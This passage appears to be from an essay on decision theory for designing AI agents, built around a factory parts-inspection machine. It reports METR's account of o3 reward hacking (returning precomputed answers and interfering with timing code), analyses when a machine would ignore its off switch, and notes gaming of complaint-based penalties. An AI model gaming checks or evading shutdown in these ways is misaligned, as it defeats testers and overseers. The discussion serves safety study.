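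The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee both the offers and its own later choices. Such an agent gives up the egg only if some later option is not worse than the egg, and the rule permits that option. The agent cannot prefer a forbidden option to the permitted one. Every forbidden option is worse than the egg, so if the agent preferred one of them to the permitted option, the permitted option would by transitivity be worse than the egg too.

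Gustafsson had already constructed a harder case, the Precaution Money Pump. With the egg and the album it goes as follows.

| Step | The agent can take | Or |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the egg minus $1 | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | the egg minus $2 | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | the album | go on to step 4 |
| 4 | the egg | take the album minus $1 |

At step 4, an agent without Thornley's rule might take either the egg or the album minus $1. Continuing from step 3 therefore risks the album minus $1 and offers nothing the agent prefers to the album, so a cautious agent takes the album at step 3. At step 2, the agent is then choosing between the album and the egg minus $2, and might take either. Continuing from step 1 therefore risks the egg minus $2 and offers nothing the agent prefers to the egg minus $1. So the agent pays $1 for the egg at step 1, although it could have continued to step 4 and taken the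 egg for nothing.

Under Thornley's rule, the agent does not have to pay. It will not take the egg minus $2 after refusing the egg minus $1, or the album minus $1 after refusing the album. Gustafsson accepts that a requirement like this, which he calls the Conservative Approach, would block his argument. It has an agent keep to a plan unless it prefers to depart from it. He argues that rationality does not require this, because the album is no longer available by step 4, so the fact that the agent could have had it is a sunk cost. In an online reply to a similar proposal, he added that completing one's preferences also prevents these losses, so avoiding them cannot by itself be a reason to adopt the rule.

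This objection is strong against the rule as a requirement of rationality but weaker against it as a design, because a designer can install the rule whether or not the machine has a reason to follow it at step 4. The machine then has to remember what it has refused, and its choices depend on the order in which offers arrive. After many refusals, the machine may be hard to distinguish from an agent with complete preferences. If the owner has no particular wish to leave a gap in the machine's preferences, filling it is simpler.

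In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict a machine's behaviour, but says nobody has found one for continuity. An owner who won't accept any chance of an injury, however small, in exchange for higher output violates continuity. That owner will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or a far smaller one. The owner gets something they want for the penny, so the payment is not a guaranteed loss, though it may look extravagant. According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales also denies both that AI systems will necessarily avoid exploitation and that knowing a system maximizes expected utility would be enough to predict what it does.

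Despite these disputes, expected utility remains a sensible default when the owner can compare every outcome and weigh every risk against the possible gain. Otherwise, the theorem does not show that the missing utilities exist, and a designer who fills them in adds preferences the owner doesn't have.

### Goals as rewards over time

The designer of a learning system usually states its goal as a reward, a number for each step. The system's task is to maximize the expected total reward. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximizing such a total can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes.

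In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling and colleagues worked out what preferences must be like for this to be true. They applied the four axioms to lotteries over histories and added a fifth. To see what it requires when there is no discounting, let t be a single step, such as shipping a good part, and let A and B be two ways the rest of the day might go. One coin toss gives either t followed by A, or B alone. Another gives either t followed by B, or A alone. The fifth axiom requires indifference between the two tosses. Writing u for utility, this means that

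u(t, A) − u(A) = u(t, B) − u(B)

Step t therefore adds the same amount, its reward, whatever follows it. With discounting, the axiom weights the two sides of the coin unequally, which gives u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A), where r(t) is the reward and γ(t) is the discount factor, which may depend on the step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a utility function of this form represents them.

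Reasonable owners can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a customer will tolerate one defective part, which costs the owner 100, but will cancel the contract after a second, which costs a further 1,000. Shipping the first defective part then makes a later one ten times as costly, while a later good part is still worth 10. No discount factor can represent this change, because it would scale both values equally. The designer can solve the problem by including a count of the defective parts the customer has received in the machine's state, so that the first and second have different rewards.

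In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues studied the related question of which tasks a Markov reward can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and act. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. They also gave algorithms that construct a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does.

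For example, suppose good parts arrive alternately on a left and a right belt, and the machine sends each one to the north or south warehouse. The owner wants all the parts in one warehouse and doesn't mind which. Let a and b be the rewards for sending a part north and south from the left belt, and c and d the corresponding rewards for the right belt.

| Policy (left belt, right belt) | Acceptable? | Reward per pair of parts |
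|---|---|---|
| North, north | Yes | a + c |
| South, south | Yes | b + d |
| North, south | No | a + d |
| South, north | No | b + c |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. If the machine remembers where it sent the previous part, the designer can instead give it a reward of 1 for using the same warehouse again.

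In both examples, including more of the machine's history in its state removes the difficulty. This makes the machine's problem larger, and it does not help an owner whose preferences violate completeness or continuity, because those preferences cannot be expressed as a single total, whatever the state includes.

### A goal that leaves something out

Suppose the designer gives the machine a reward of 10 for every part it ships and forgets to penalize defects. Under this stated goal, the machine should ship everything, which scores 10 per part, the highest score possible. But the true value of shipping everything is −1 per part. A less capable machine that scrapped half the parts at random would do less damage, with a true value of −0.5 per part.

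Adding a penalty may not be enough. The machine cannot detect which shipped parts are defective, so the designer penalizes it for customer complaints instead. If every defective part produced a complaint, a penalty of 110 would change the stated utility of shipping one from 10 to −100. But if only one in five does, the average penalty is 22 and the stated utility is −12. Testing parts then has a lower expected utility than shipping them untested, so the machine still ships everything.

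The designer can correct for missing complaints by raising the charge to 550, as long as the machine has no influence over who complains. If it can also choose which customer gets which part, it can earn more by sending doubtful parts to customers who rarely complain, and the measurement behind the correction will no longer be accurate.

People who measure AI systems now face this problem too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR reported that one model's measured time horizon depended heavily on whether cheating, in which the model passes the checks without doing the task, was counted as success or failure.

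METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had described this kind of cheating a year earlier. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 was supposed to write a fast program. Instead, it found the correct answer that the grading software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the code that timed the program. Like the customer complaints, the checks were a proxy for what the testers wanted. Such a case does not establish what goal the model itself has, since training can instil goals that nobody stated.

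### Treating the goal as uncertain

One response is to have the machine treat the stated goal as evidence about what the owner wants. Suppose it gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, the owner really does value every shipped part at 10. Under the second, a defective part is worth −100, as in the original table.

| Policy | Every shipped part is worth 10 | Defective parts are worth −100 | Average |
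|---|---|---|---|
| Ship untested | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Test, ship if it passes, otherwise scrap | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.65 |

The uncertain machine tests, because testing costs little if the first hypothesis is true and saves a lot if the second is. It would ship parts untested only if it were more than about 72% sure of the first. It also has a reason to ask. If the owner told it which hypothesis was true, it could expect 8.05 per part, or 1.4 more than it gets by guessing well. (The comparison assumes that utilities under the two hypotheses are on the same scale, which the designer has to ensure.)

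*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) generalizes this idea as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what produces it. The robot has a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as it watches the person act. Knowing this, the person may act partly to teach. For instance, an owner who normally lets parts through might scrap one in front of the robot to show that defects matter. Inferring the person's goal is hard when they make mistakes.

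*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same researchers, examines when such a machine would let a person stop it. Suppose the inspection machine has no test and is about to ship a batch. Shipping is equally likely to be worth 10 or −1 per part, so going ahead is worth 4.5 on average, while switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits and lets an owner who knows the true value decide, the owner will allow the shipment if it is worth 10 and stop it if it is worth −1, so waiting is worth 5 on average.

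The extra 0.5 depends on the machine being uncertain and the owner being reliable. A machine that was sure of the true value would gain nothing by waiting. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 5.5e, which is less than 4.5 once the owner errs more than 1 time in 11. If the machine knew the owner's error rate was that high, it would do better, by its own estimate, to ignore the off switch. A more serious failure is possible if the true goal is not among the machine's hypotheses, because the machine may then become confident of a wrong goal and stop deferring.

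### Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

A designer who doubts the stated goal can also make the machine pursue it less intensely. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over acts or plans, such as the plans that experienced human inspectors would produce. It ranks these by expected utility under the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. An ordinary maximizer would take the highest-ranked plan it could find anywhere.

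The method comes with a guarantee about costs that the stated goal leaves out. If c is any hidden cost that is never negative, then

E(c under the quantilizer) ≤ (1/q) × E(c under the trusted distribution)

With q set at 10%, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times what it would be under the trusted distribution, because choosing from the top tenth makes each remaining plan ten times as likely as before. The designer does not need to know what the hidden cost is. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing that satisfies this bound for every possible hidden cost has a higher expected utility by the stated goal.

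Suppose the inspectors have 1,000 equally likely plans for running a shift, and one of them would damage a customer's equipment at a cost of 5,000. A plan drawn at random has an expected hidden cost of 5. If the dangerous plan scores in the top 100, a 10% quantilizer has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, and the expected hidden cost rises to 50. A maximizer might choose that plan every time, at a cost of 5,000.

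The guarantee is much less useful for harms that are already common. Under their best policy, the inspectors ship 10 defective parts in every 1,000. Ten times that is 100, the total number of defective parts, so the bound would allow the quantilizer to ship everything. A larger q would give more protection but would also keep the machine closer to what the inspectors already do.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. If the machine quantilizes three choices separately, a harmful combination of the three could become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing the whole plan at once keeps the limit at ten times, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

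## Representing uncertainty and choosing a rule

So far the inspection machine has always had a defect rate to work with. Suppose the factory changes supplier. Nobody has records for the new parts, and the engineer will say only that the defect rate, p, is somewhere between 1% and 60%. The designer can drop three of the machine's six policies at once, because each does worse than some other policy at every rate in that range. The other three have these expected utilities per part:

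- Ship untested: 10 − 110p
- Test, ship if it passes, otherwise scrap: 8 − 19p
- Scrap untested: 0

Shipping is best below a rate of about 2.2%, scrapping is best above about 42%, and using the test is best in between. The engineer's range includes all three regions. The designer therefore has to decide how the machine should represent uncertainty about p, and which rule should combine that representation with the utilities. These choices depend on each other, because some rules need a probability for every state and others need only a list of possible states.

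### The case for a single distribution

Savage held that an agent with consistent preferences already has a probability for every event that matters to it, and that its bets reveal these probabilities. In his example, a person with a brown egg and a white egg wins a dollar if the one they pick turns out to be good. If they pick the brown egg, they think it is more likely to be good. The designer could similarly let the engineer choose between winning a prize if p is above 30% and winning the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If the engineer has no preference between the two bets, they assign a 50% probability to p being above 30%.

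Such bets fit together into one distribution only if the person's preferences satisfy certain postulates. The best known comes from the "sure-thing principle". For example, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, should buy it without knowing who will win. In the formal version, if two acts have the same result in some state, that result makes no difference to the choice between them. Another postulate requires that the size of a prize not affect which event the person would rather bet on. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) gives a compact version of the theorem. In a finite problem, an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms if and only if some probability measure and some utility function rank its acts by expected utility.

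If the engineer thinks every rate from 1% to 60% is equally likely, the average rate is 30.5%. Only this average matters for a single part, because each policy's value is linear in the rate p. At that average, shipping is worth about −23.6, testing about 2.2 and scrapping 0, so the machine should test.

With a single distribution, the machine can answer every question, including how much a further observation is worth. Critics usually object that these answers are more precise than the engineer's knowledge. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, adds that Savage's axioms require consistency but not accuracy. An engineer who was certain, for no reason, that the rate was 60% could satisfy all of them.

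### Small worlds

Savage limited his own theory more strictly than many of his followers have. He compared it to the proverb "look before you leap". Following the proverb to its extreme would mean choosing one policy for the rest of your life, covering every contingency. He called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People have to isolate a small problem and apply the theory there, and he could not give general rules for isolating one.

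According to Binmore, Savage needed small worlds because of how he thought people form priors. A person imagines each possible course of evidence and asks what they would believe after seeing it. These snap judgements usually conflict, so the person adjusts them until they are consistent. Bayes's rule can recover all these beliefs from a single prior only once they are consistent. Considering every possible course of evidence in advance is feasible only if there are few of them.

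On the inspection line, the engineer's range of defect rates implies that the test should fail between 10.8% and 58% of parts. If 95% fail, a machine using Bayes's rule will become confident that the defect rate is 60%, the highest it considers. A competent engineer would instead check whether the tester was broken.

A small world can also mislead when nothing surprising happens. Suppose the engineer gives the next delivery a 1 in 3 chance of being bad, and the prize for a correct bet is a crate of spare parts. The crate is worth 200 if the delivery is bad and 100 if it is good, so either bet has an expected value of about 67. The engineer is indifferent between the bets, and an observer who assumes the crate's value is fixed will infer a probability of 1/2. Savage worked out the general form of this error. He thought people were unlikely to make it, but he could not find a practical test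 that would rule it out.

*Defeasible Decisions* (2013) proposes that an agent start with a small model and enlarge it while deliberating, accepting that new considerations may reverse its choice. Such an agent might make one bet and later find that further thought would have recommended a second bet that, combined with the first, guarantees a loss. The paper regards this as harmless, because nobody who had already made the first bet would make the second.

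### What Wald's theorem guarantees

The statistician Abraham Wald arrived at Bayesian rules without assuming that anyone has a prior. He judged a decision rule by its expected loss in each state separately. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) proved that, under certain conditions, for every decision rule there is one that is Bayes-optimal for some prior and does at least as well in every state. Results of this kind are called complete class theorems.

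A simplified version of the parts problem shows why. Suppose the only possible defect rates are 1% and 60%, and plot each policy's value at 1% on the horizontal axis and its value at 60% on the vertical axis. Shipping is at (8.9, −56), testing at (7.81, −3.4) and scrapping at (0, 0). A machine that picks among them at random can reach any point in the triangle they form. An admissible policy has no other point above it or to its right, so it lies on the triangle's upper-right edge. Through any point on that edge, one can draw a straight line that has the whole triangle on one side. The line's slope gives a weight for each defect rate, and no policy has a higher weighted average value than the one at that point. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior.

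Wald called his conditions weak, but *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) describes the compactness and continuity assumptions behind theorems like his as strong. (Compactness roughly means that the states and rules do not extend without limit.) According to *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), the Bayesian rules generally do not form a complete class in problems that are not compact. Wald extended the class by adding limits of Bayesian rules. For example, someone who estimates an unknown length by reporting an instrument's reading may be using an admissible rule that is not Bayesian for any prior but is the limit of Bayesian rules with wider and wider priors.

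The converse does not always hold. Suppose the machine has a free alarm that detects cracked parts, but the machine's prior gives cracks a probability of zero. Ignoring the alarm is then Bayes-optimal, although acting on it is never worse and sometimes better. *On Experiments* (2025) states the theorem as an "if and only if", which holds only under extra conditions that exclude such cases.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine which prior the designer should use. Shipping everything, testing, and scrapping everything are each Bayes-optimal for some prior over the engineer's range. The theorem lets the designer discard wasteful policies, such as paying for a test and ignoring the result, which the designer had already done here.

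### Where a prior might come from

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a possibility. A uniform prior over defect rates from 1% to 60% has an average rate of 30.5%. The same range can be described as 1.67 to 100 parts for every defective one, and a uniform prior over that number has an average defect rate of only 4.2%.

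A machine with either prior would use the test. If the tester broke down, the machine would have to compare the average rate with the 9.1% at which shipping and scrapping are equally good. It would scrap every part with one prior and ship every part with the other, though both priors supposedly express the same ignorance. Binmore objects more broadly that the principle takes the list of states for granted. He asks how someone can be sure of the list while knowing nothing about how likely each state is. The universal priors used in theories of general learning raise a similar question about the language used to describe hypotheses.

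Evidence often makes the choice of prior less important. Binmore notes that the theorems usually cited for this assume a finite set of states and a prior that gives each state a nonzero probability. How quickly an agent's beliefs approach the truth still depends on its prior.

### When the truth is not on the list

Those theorems also depend on realizability, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the machine considers only defect rates of 1% and 60%, gives them equal probability at first, and tests its first 1,000 parts. The true rate is 20%, so about 260 parts fail. The expected number of failures is 108 at a rate of 1% and 580 at 60%. Neither rate fits well, but 260 failures are far more probable at 1%, so Bayes's rule makes the machine practically certain of that rate. It then ships everything and loses 12 per part, while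 testing would have earned 4.2.

The hypothesis that best predicts the data can still lead to the worst available policy. More data would only have made the machine more confident in its mistake. It would have done better with the hypothesis that fitted the data worse, because if it had believed the rate was 60%, it would have scrapped everything and lost nothing.

Here the designer can solve the problem by adding more rates to the list. But the rate may drift, or the supplier may start sending its worst parts to factories that don't test. An exact description of a large environment would also have to include the computer running the agent, which is far too small to hold that description. So outside small problems, a designer should expect realizability to fail and ask how badly the agent will do when that happens.

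### The worst case and the greatest regret

A designer who distrusts every available prior can use a rule that doesn't require one. The maximin rule selects the policy whose worst result is best. Minimax regret selects the policy whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret at a given defect rate is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for that rate. Each policy's worst value and greatest regret occur at one end of the engineer's range.

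| Policy | Value at 1% | Value at 60% | Greatest regret | Average, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship untested | 8.9 | −56 | 56 | −23.6 |
| Test, ship if it passes, otherwise scrap | 7.8 | −3.4 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Scrap untested | 0 | 0 | 8.9 | 0 |

The maximin choice is to scrap every part, because that is the only policy that can't lose money. The minimax regret choice is to use the test, because scrapping could earn 8.9 less per part than the best policy, while testing could earn at most 3.4 less.

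Maximin makes most sense against an opponent, for example if the supplier could see the machine's policy and wanted to hurt the factory. Otherwise the rule can be absurdly pessimistic. Savage discusses an example by the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, in which someone watches a coin land many times and then predicts the next toss by naming a number between 0 and 1. The fine is the square of the difference between that number and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Naming 1/2 brings a fine of exactly 1/4 whatever happens. Any other number has a higher expected fine if the coin is fair, so its worst case is worse, and maximin recommends 1/2 even after a million heads in a row.

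The inspection machine would have the same problem on a long run of parts. Every test is a waste if the rate is 60%, so a maximin machine never tests anything and never finds out whether the rate is 1%. Savage proposed minimizing the greatest regret instead. This rule, minimax regret, does use the coin's record, and its greatest regret shrinks as the record gets longer.

There are also rules between the average and the worst case. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a formula that covers the whole range with one parameter, β:

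V = (1/β) × log Σ P(s) × exp(β × U(s))

where s runs over the states. As β approaches 0, V approaches the ordinary expected utility. As β goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst case, and as β goes to plus infinity it approaches the best. If rates of 1% and 60% are equally likely, the policy that uses the test is worth 2.2 when β is close to 0, 0.7 when it is −0.1, and −0.4 when it is −0.2. The machine therefore switches to scrapping at about −0.16. The formula makes the degree of caution explicit, but the designer still has to choose it, and also has to supply the prior again.

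Randomising can reduce the greatest regret. A machine that tests 79% of parts and scraps the other 21% untested has a regret of 2.7 at both ends of the range, compared with a greatest regret of 3.4 for always testing. A machine with a single prior never gains by randomising in this way, although it may be indifferent. For example, under a prior that gives 70% probability to the 60% rate and 30% to the 1% rate, testing and scrapping are almost equally good. The randomised policy, which the designer reached without a prior, is therefore also Bayes-optimal for a prior very close to that one, as expected from Wald's theorem.

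Herman Chernoff raised what became the standard objection to minimax regret: adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose the new supplier offers to take back untested parts, paying 11 for each defective part and charging 1 for each good one. Returning a part is worth 12p − 1, which is −0.9 at a defect rate of 1% and 6.2 at 60%. If the machine doesn't randomise, the greatest regret is now 9.6 for testing, 9.8 for returning and still 8.9 for scrapping. The offer makes the machine switch from testing to scrapping, even though it returns no parts.

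Under minimax regret, adding a third option can change the choice between the first two. Savage compared this to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken. He agreed that this behaviour would be absurd in a rule that claimed to find the best act, but he thought of minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases where people's beliefs are too vague to define a best act. He also thought the behaviour was natural in a group. For example, a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck.

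Another of his examples shows how much the rule can give up for a small guarantee. To estimate a coin's chance of heads from 100,000 tosses, most people would use the proportion of heads observed. The minimax estimate is slightly closer to 1/2. This reduces the expected squared error by at most 0.64%, and only if the true chance is within about 0.04 of 1/2. At a true chance of 0.6, the ordinary estimate is already 3.5% better, and its advantage grows as the true chance moves further from 1/2.

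On the inspection line, the uniform prior and minimax regret both favour the test. Maximin gives a different answer only because the engineer's range includes rates above 42%. The designer should find out whether rates that high are realistic before arguing further about rules.

### Ellsberg's urn and sets of probabilities

Maximin over the whole range ignores everything the engineer believes about p except its limits. A less drastic approach is to give the machine the set of all probability distributions the engineer considers reasonable. The usual motivation is a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. In the version Binmore describes, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 others that are black or white in unknown proportions. People usually prefer betting on red to betting on black. In the standard account, they also prefer betting on "black or white" to betting on "red or white".

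No single probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black has a probability below 1/3, and preferring "black or white" to "red or white" implies the same about white, but black and white together have a probability of 2/3. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two pairs of bets differ only in whether a white ball wins.

The maximin expected utility rule fits these preferences. It ranks each act by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. Red ranks above black because it has a 1/3 chance of winning under every distribution, while black might have no chance. "Black or white" ranks above "red or white" because it is certain to have a 2/3 chance, while "red or white" might have only 1/3. On the inspection line, if the engineer's reasonable distributions had average defect rates between 5% and 40%, testing would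 be worth at least 0.4 under all of them, and a machine using this rule would test.

The experiments are weaker support than they first appear. Many have found the typical choices, but Binmore reports that he and two colleagues found very little aversion to unknown probabilities when they presented the problem as a small world. He says others have had similar results. He thinks the choices depend crucially on whether subjects suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw. In one study, just asking people whether they trusted the experimenter made them more averse. Someone who suspects a trick has a sensible reason to plan for the worst, but that reason doesn't apply to a defect rate that is merely unknown.

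A designer should worry more about what happens when the agent learns something. Suppose a maximin agent has bet on "black or white" and then learns that the ball is not white. If it updates every distribution in its set by Bayes's rule, the lowest probability of red is now 1/3 and the lowest probability of black is 0, so the agent would pay to switch its bet to "red or white". Both bets win if the ball is white, so the choice between them matters only if it is not, and in that case the agent pays to reverse its original choice.

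### Learning with sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with both this reversal and the failure of realizability. Its hypotheses are convex sets of distributions, meaning that a set with two distributions also contains every mixture of them. A hypothesis can therefore make a definite prediction about one part of the world and none about the rest. For example, it might give a 5% defect rate for parts from the left belt and allow anything on the right belt.

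The machine can learn that this hypothesis is true even if nothing on its list accurately describes the right belt. It plans for the worst that the hypothesis allows, so it can use what it knows about the left belt while guarding against surprises on the right. The aim is to prove that an agent will eventually do about as well as the worst case under a true hypothesis permits. The list must still include a true hypothesis, but a partial description is much easier to include than a complete one. A vague hypothesis guarantees little, though, and if it allows any outcome, the agent's rule becomes ordinary maximin.

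The agent can avoid the reversal in Ellsberg's urn by recording what it would have won in the cases it has now ruled out. Suppose w of the 30 balls are white. Either bet would have won on a white ball, so the agent credits both with w/30. The bet on black adds (20 − w)/30, for a total of 2/3 whatever w is. The bet on red adds 10/30, for a total that could be as low as 1/3. The agent therefore bets on black, as it planned.

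One drawback is that the agent's response to evidence depends on its goals and on what might have happened, as well as on what did happen. The theory may also need too much computation to run in practice, but it could still be useful as a standard for proving what simpler algorithms achieve.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected utility has another weakness when the stakes have no limit, because a large enough payoff can outweigh its low probability. In a dialogue by Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice its value tomorrow. Pascal says this is too unlikely, so the mugger raises the offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky had named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007.

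If paying costs c and the promised benefit is V, an expected utility maximizer pays whenever p × V > c, where p is its probability that the promise is true. For any fixed p above zero, the mugger can name a V large enough to meet this condition. Suppose a note on the conveyor belt claims that shipping the next part will cause a loss of 10¹⁵. If the part would otherwise earn 10, the machine can ignore the note only if it puts the probability that the note is true below 1 in 100 trillion, and the note's writer can always claim a larger loss. Even without a mugger, if possible utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, the agent's expected utilities may not add up to a definite number. Switching to maximin would not help, because it counts any disaster on the list in full, however improbable.

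A bounded utility function limits how good or bad an outcome can be. If no loss can exceed 1,000,000, the machine can ignore the note whenever its probability is below 1 in 100,000. The idea is old. Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a game with an infinite average prize. But a game with even larger prizes has an infinite average logarithm too, and the mathematician Gabriel Cramer concluded that the utility of money must have an upper limit. Savage agreed, pointing out that someone with a million dollars and logarithmic utility would be indifferent between keeping it and a coin toss that left them with either ten thousand or a hundred million, which he found preposterous. He also rejected the idea that death is infinitely bad, since people risk it when they cross the street to greet a friend.

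Leonard Savage did not include a postulate that utility is bounded, because unbounded utilities are often convenient in calculations. He and Peter Fishburn later discovered, to his surprise, that his postulates already implied it. If an agent satisfies all of them, someone trying to get its money therefore cannot always make up for the low probability of keeping a promise by promising more.

The objection to a bound on utility is that it is hard to decide how high to set it. If the bound is low, an agent near the limit will hardly care whether it saves a million people or a billion, and if it is high, fairly small probabilities of extreme outcomes can still dominate the agent's choices. This matters little on the inspection line, because the factory can't lose more than everything it has, but it is harder to dismiss for an agent with wider responsibilities.

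The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior instead. Few people can be in a position to affect vast numbers of others, so a person's claim to be in that position should become less probable as the number affected grows. Yudkowsky replied that an agent with such a prior would still disbelieve the claim when given evidence that would otherwise be overwhelming. Bounding utility avoids this problem because it limits how much the agent cares about the claim without preventing it from believing the evidence.

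## Planning over time and learning along the way

So far we have used the rules for handling uncertainty to compare policies for one part at a time. On a running line, what the machine does with one part can change its later choices and the information it has when making them. A policy then has to cover whole histories, and there are far too many to list in a table.

### Values for states

Planners usually avoid listing histories by describing the problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the act. (Unlike the states in the earlier tables, these can change because of what the agent does.)

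Suppose the press that makes the parts can be sound or worn. While it is sound, 10% of parts are defective and the best inspection policy earns 6.1 per part. While it is worn, half the parts are defective, and the machine can do no better than scrapping every part, which earns 0. After each part, a sound press has a 1% chance of becoming worn. The machine can skip a part and repair the press at a cost of 40. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step.

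A machine that considered only the current part would never repair a worn press, since repairing costs 40 and scrapping costs nothing. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, brings in the future by giving each state a value:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, r is the reward for the step, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a state is therefore what the best act earns now, plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. If the machine repairs a worn press, the equation gives

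V(sound) = 6.1 + 0.99 × [0.99 × V(sound) + 0.01 × V(worn)]

V(worn) = −40 + 0.99 × V(sound)

Solving the equation gives values of about 565 for a sound press and 519 for a worn one. A machine that never made repairs would get 0 from a worn press, so repairing is much better, and would remain so at any repair cost up to about 300. In larger problems, a computer can start with arbitrary values and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

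### When the state is hidden

The machine probably can't see whether the press is worn. It sees only test results, which depend on the state without revealing it. In such a problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has done and observed. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*, give the standard update after an act a and an observation y:

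b′(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) × P(s′ | s, a) × P(y | s, a, s′)

The sum runs over the old states s, and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes's rule, adjusted for the possibility that the state has changed. The test fails 18% of parts from a sound press and 50% from a worn one. If the machine starts with a 1% probability that the press is worn, one failure raises that probability to 2.7%. Five failures in a row raise it to 73%, allowing for the chance of wear between parts.

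The belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing, so the agent can treat it as the state and apply the Bellman equation to it. Testing a part can then be worthwhile even if the machine will scrap it regardless of the result, because the result also helps the machine decide whether to repair the press. But a probability can take any value from 0 to 1, so even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs, and exact planning over beliefs is intractable in general.

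### Exploring without curiosity

An agent may also be unsure how its world works, for instance how often a sound press wears out. It can treat that fact as a hidden state that never changes. The result is a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which each "hyper-state" combines the visible state s with a belief b about which environment the agent is in. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give its Bellman equation, which in the notation used here is

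V(s, b) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′, b′)]

P now averages over the environments the agent considers possible, and b′ is the agent's belief after seeing the next state. A policy that achieves these values is Bayes-optimal. It accounts for what the agent will learn from each act and how the agent will use that information.

Two slot machines show the effect. One pays 1 with a known chance of 0.6. The other also pays 1, but its chance is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The player maximizes the expected total payout, without discounting. After k payouts in n pulls of the unknown machine, Bayes's rule gives it a chance of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of paying next time. That is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one payout and 1/3 after one failure.

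With three pulls left, using the known machine throughout earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Trying the unknown one first earns 0.5 on average from that pull. If it fails, the player switches and expects 1.2 from the other two pulls. If it pays, the player stays. A second payout would raise its chance to 3/4 for the last pull, while a failure would lower it to 1/2, and the player would switch. Those two pulls are therefore worth

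2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367

and the whole plan is worth 0.5 + 1/2 × 1.367 + 1/2 × 1.2 = 1.783, slightly less than 1.8.

With four pulls left, a failure on the first pull leaves three pulls on the known machine, worth 1.8. After a payout, the player again stays. Two payouts in a row would make the last two pulls worth 3/4 + 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 1.5, and a payout followed by a failure would make them worth 1.2 on the known machine. The three pulls after a first payout are therefore worth

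2/3 + 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067

and the whole plan is worth 0.5 + 1/2 × 2.067 + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.433. This is more than the 2.4 from starting with the known machine.

| Pulls left | Known machine first | Unknown machine first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 |

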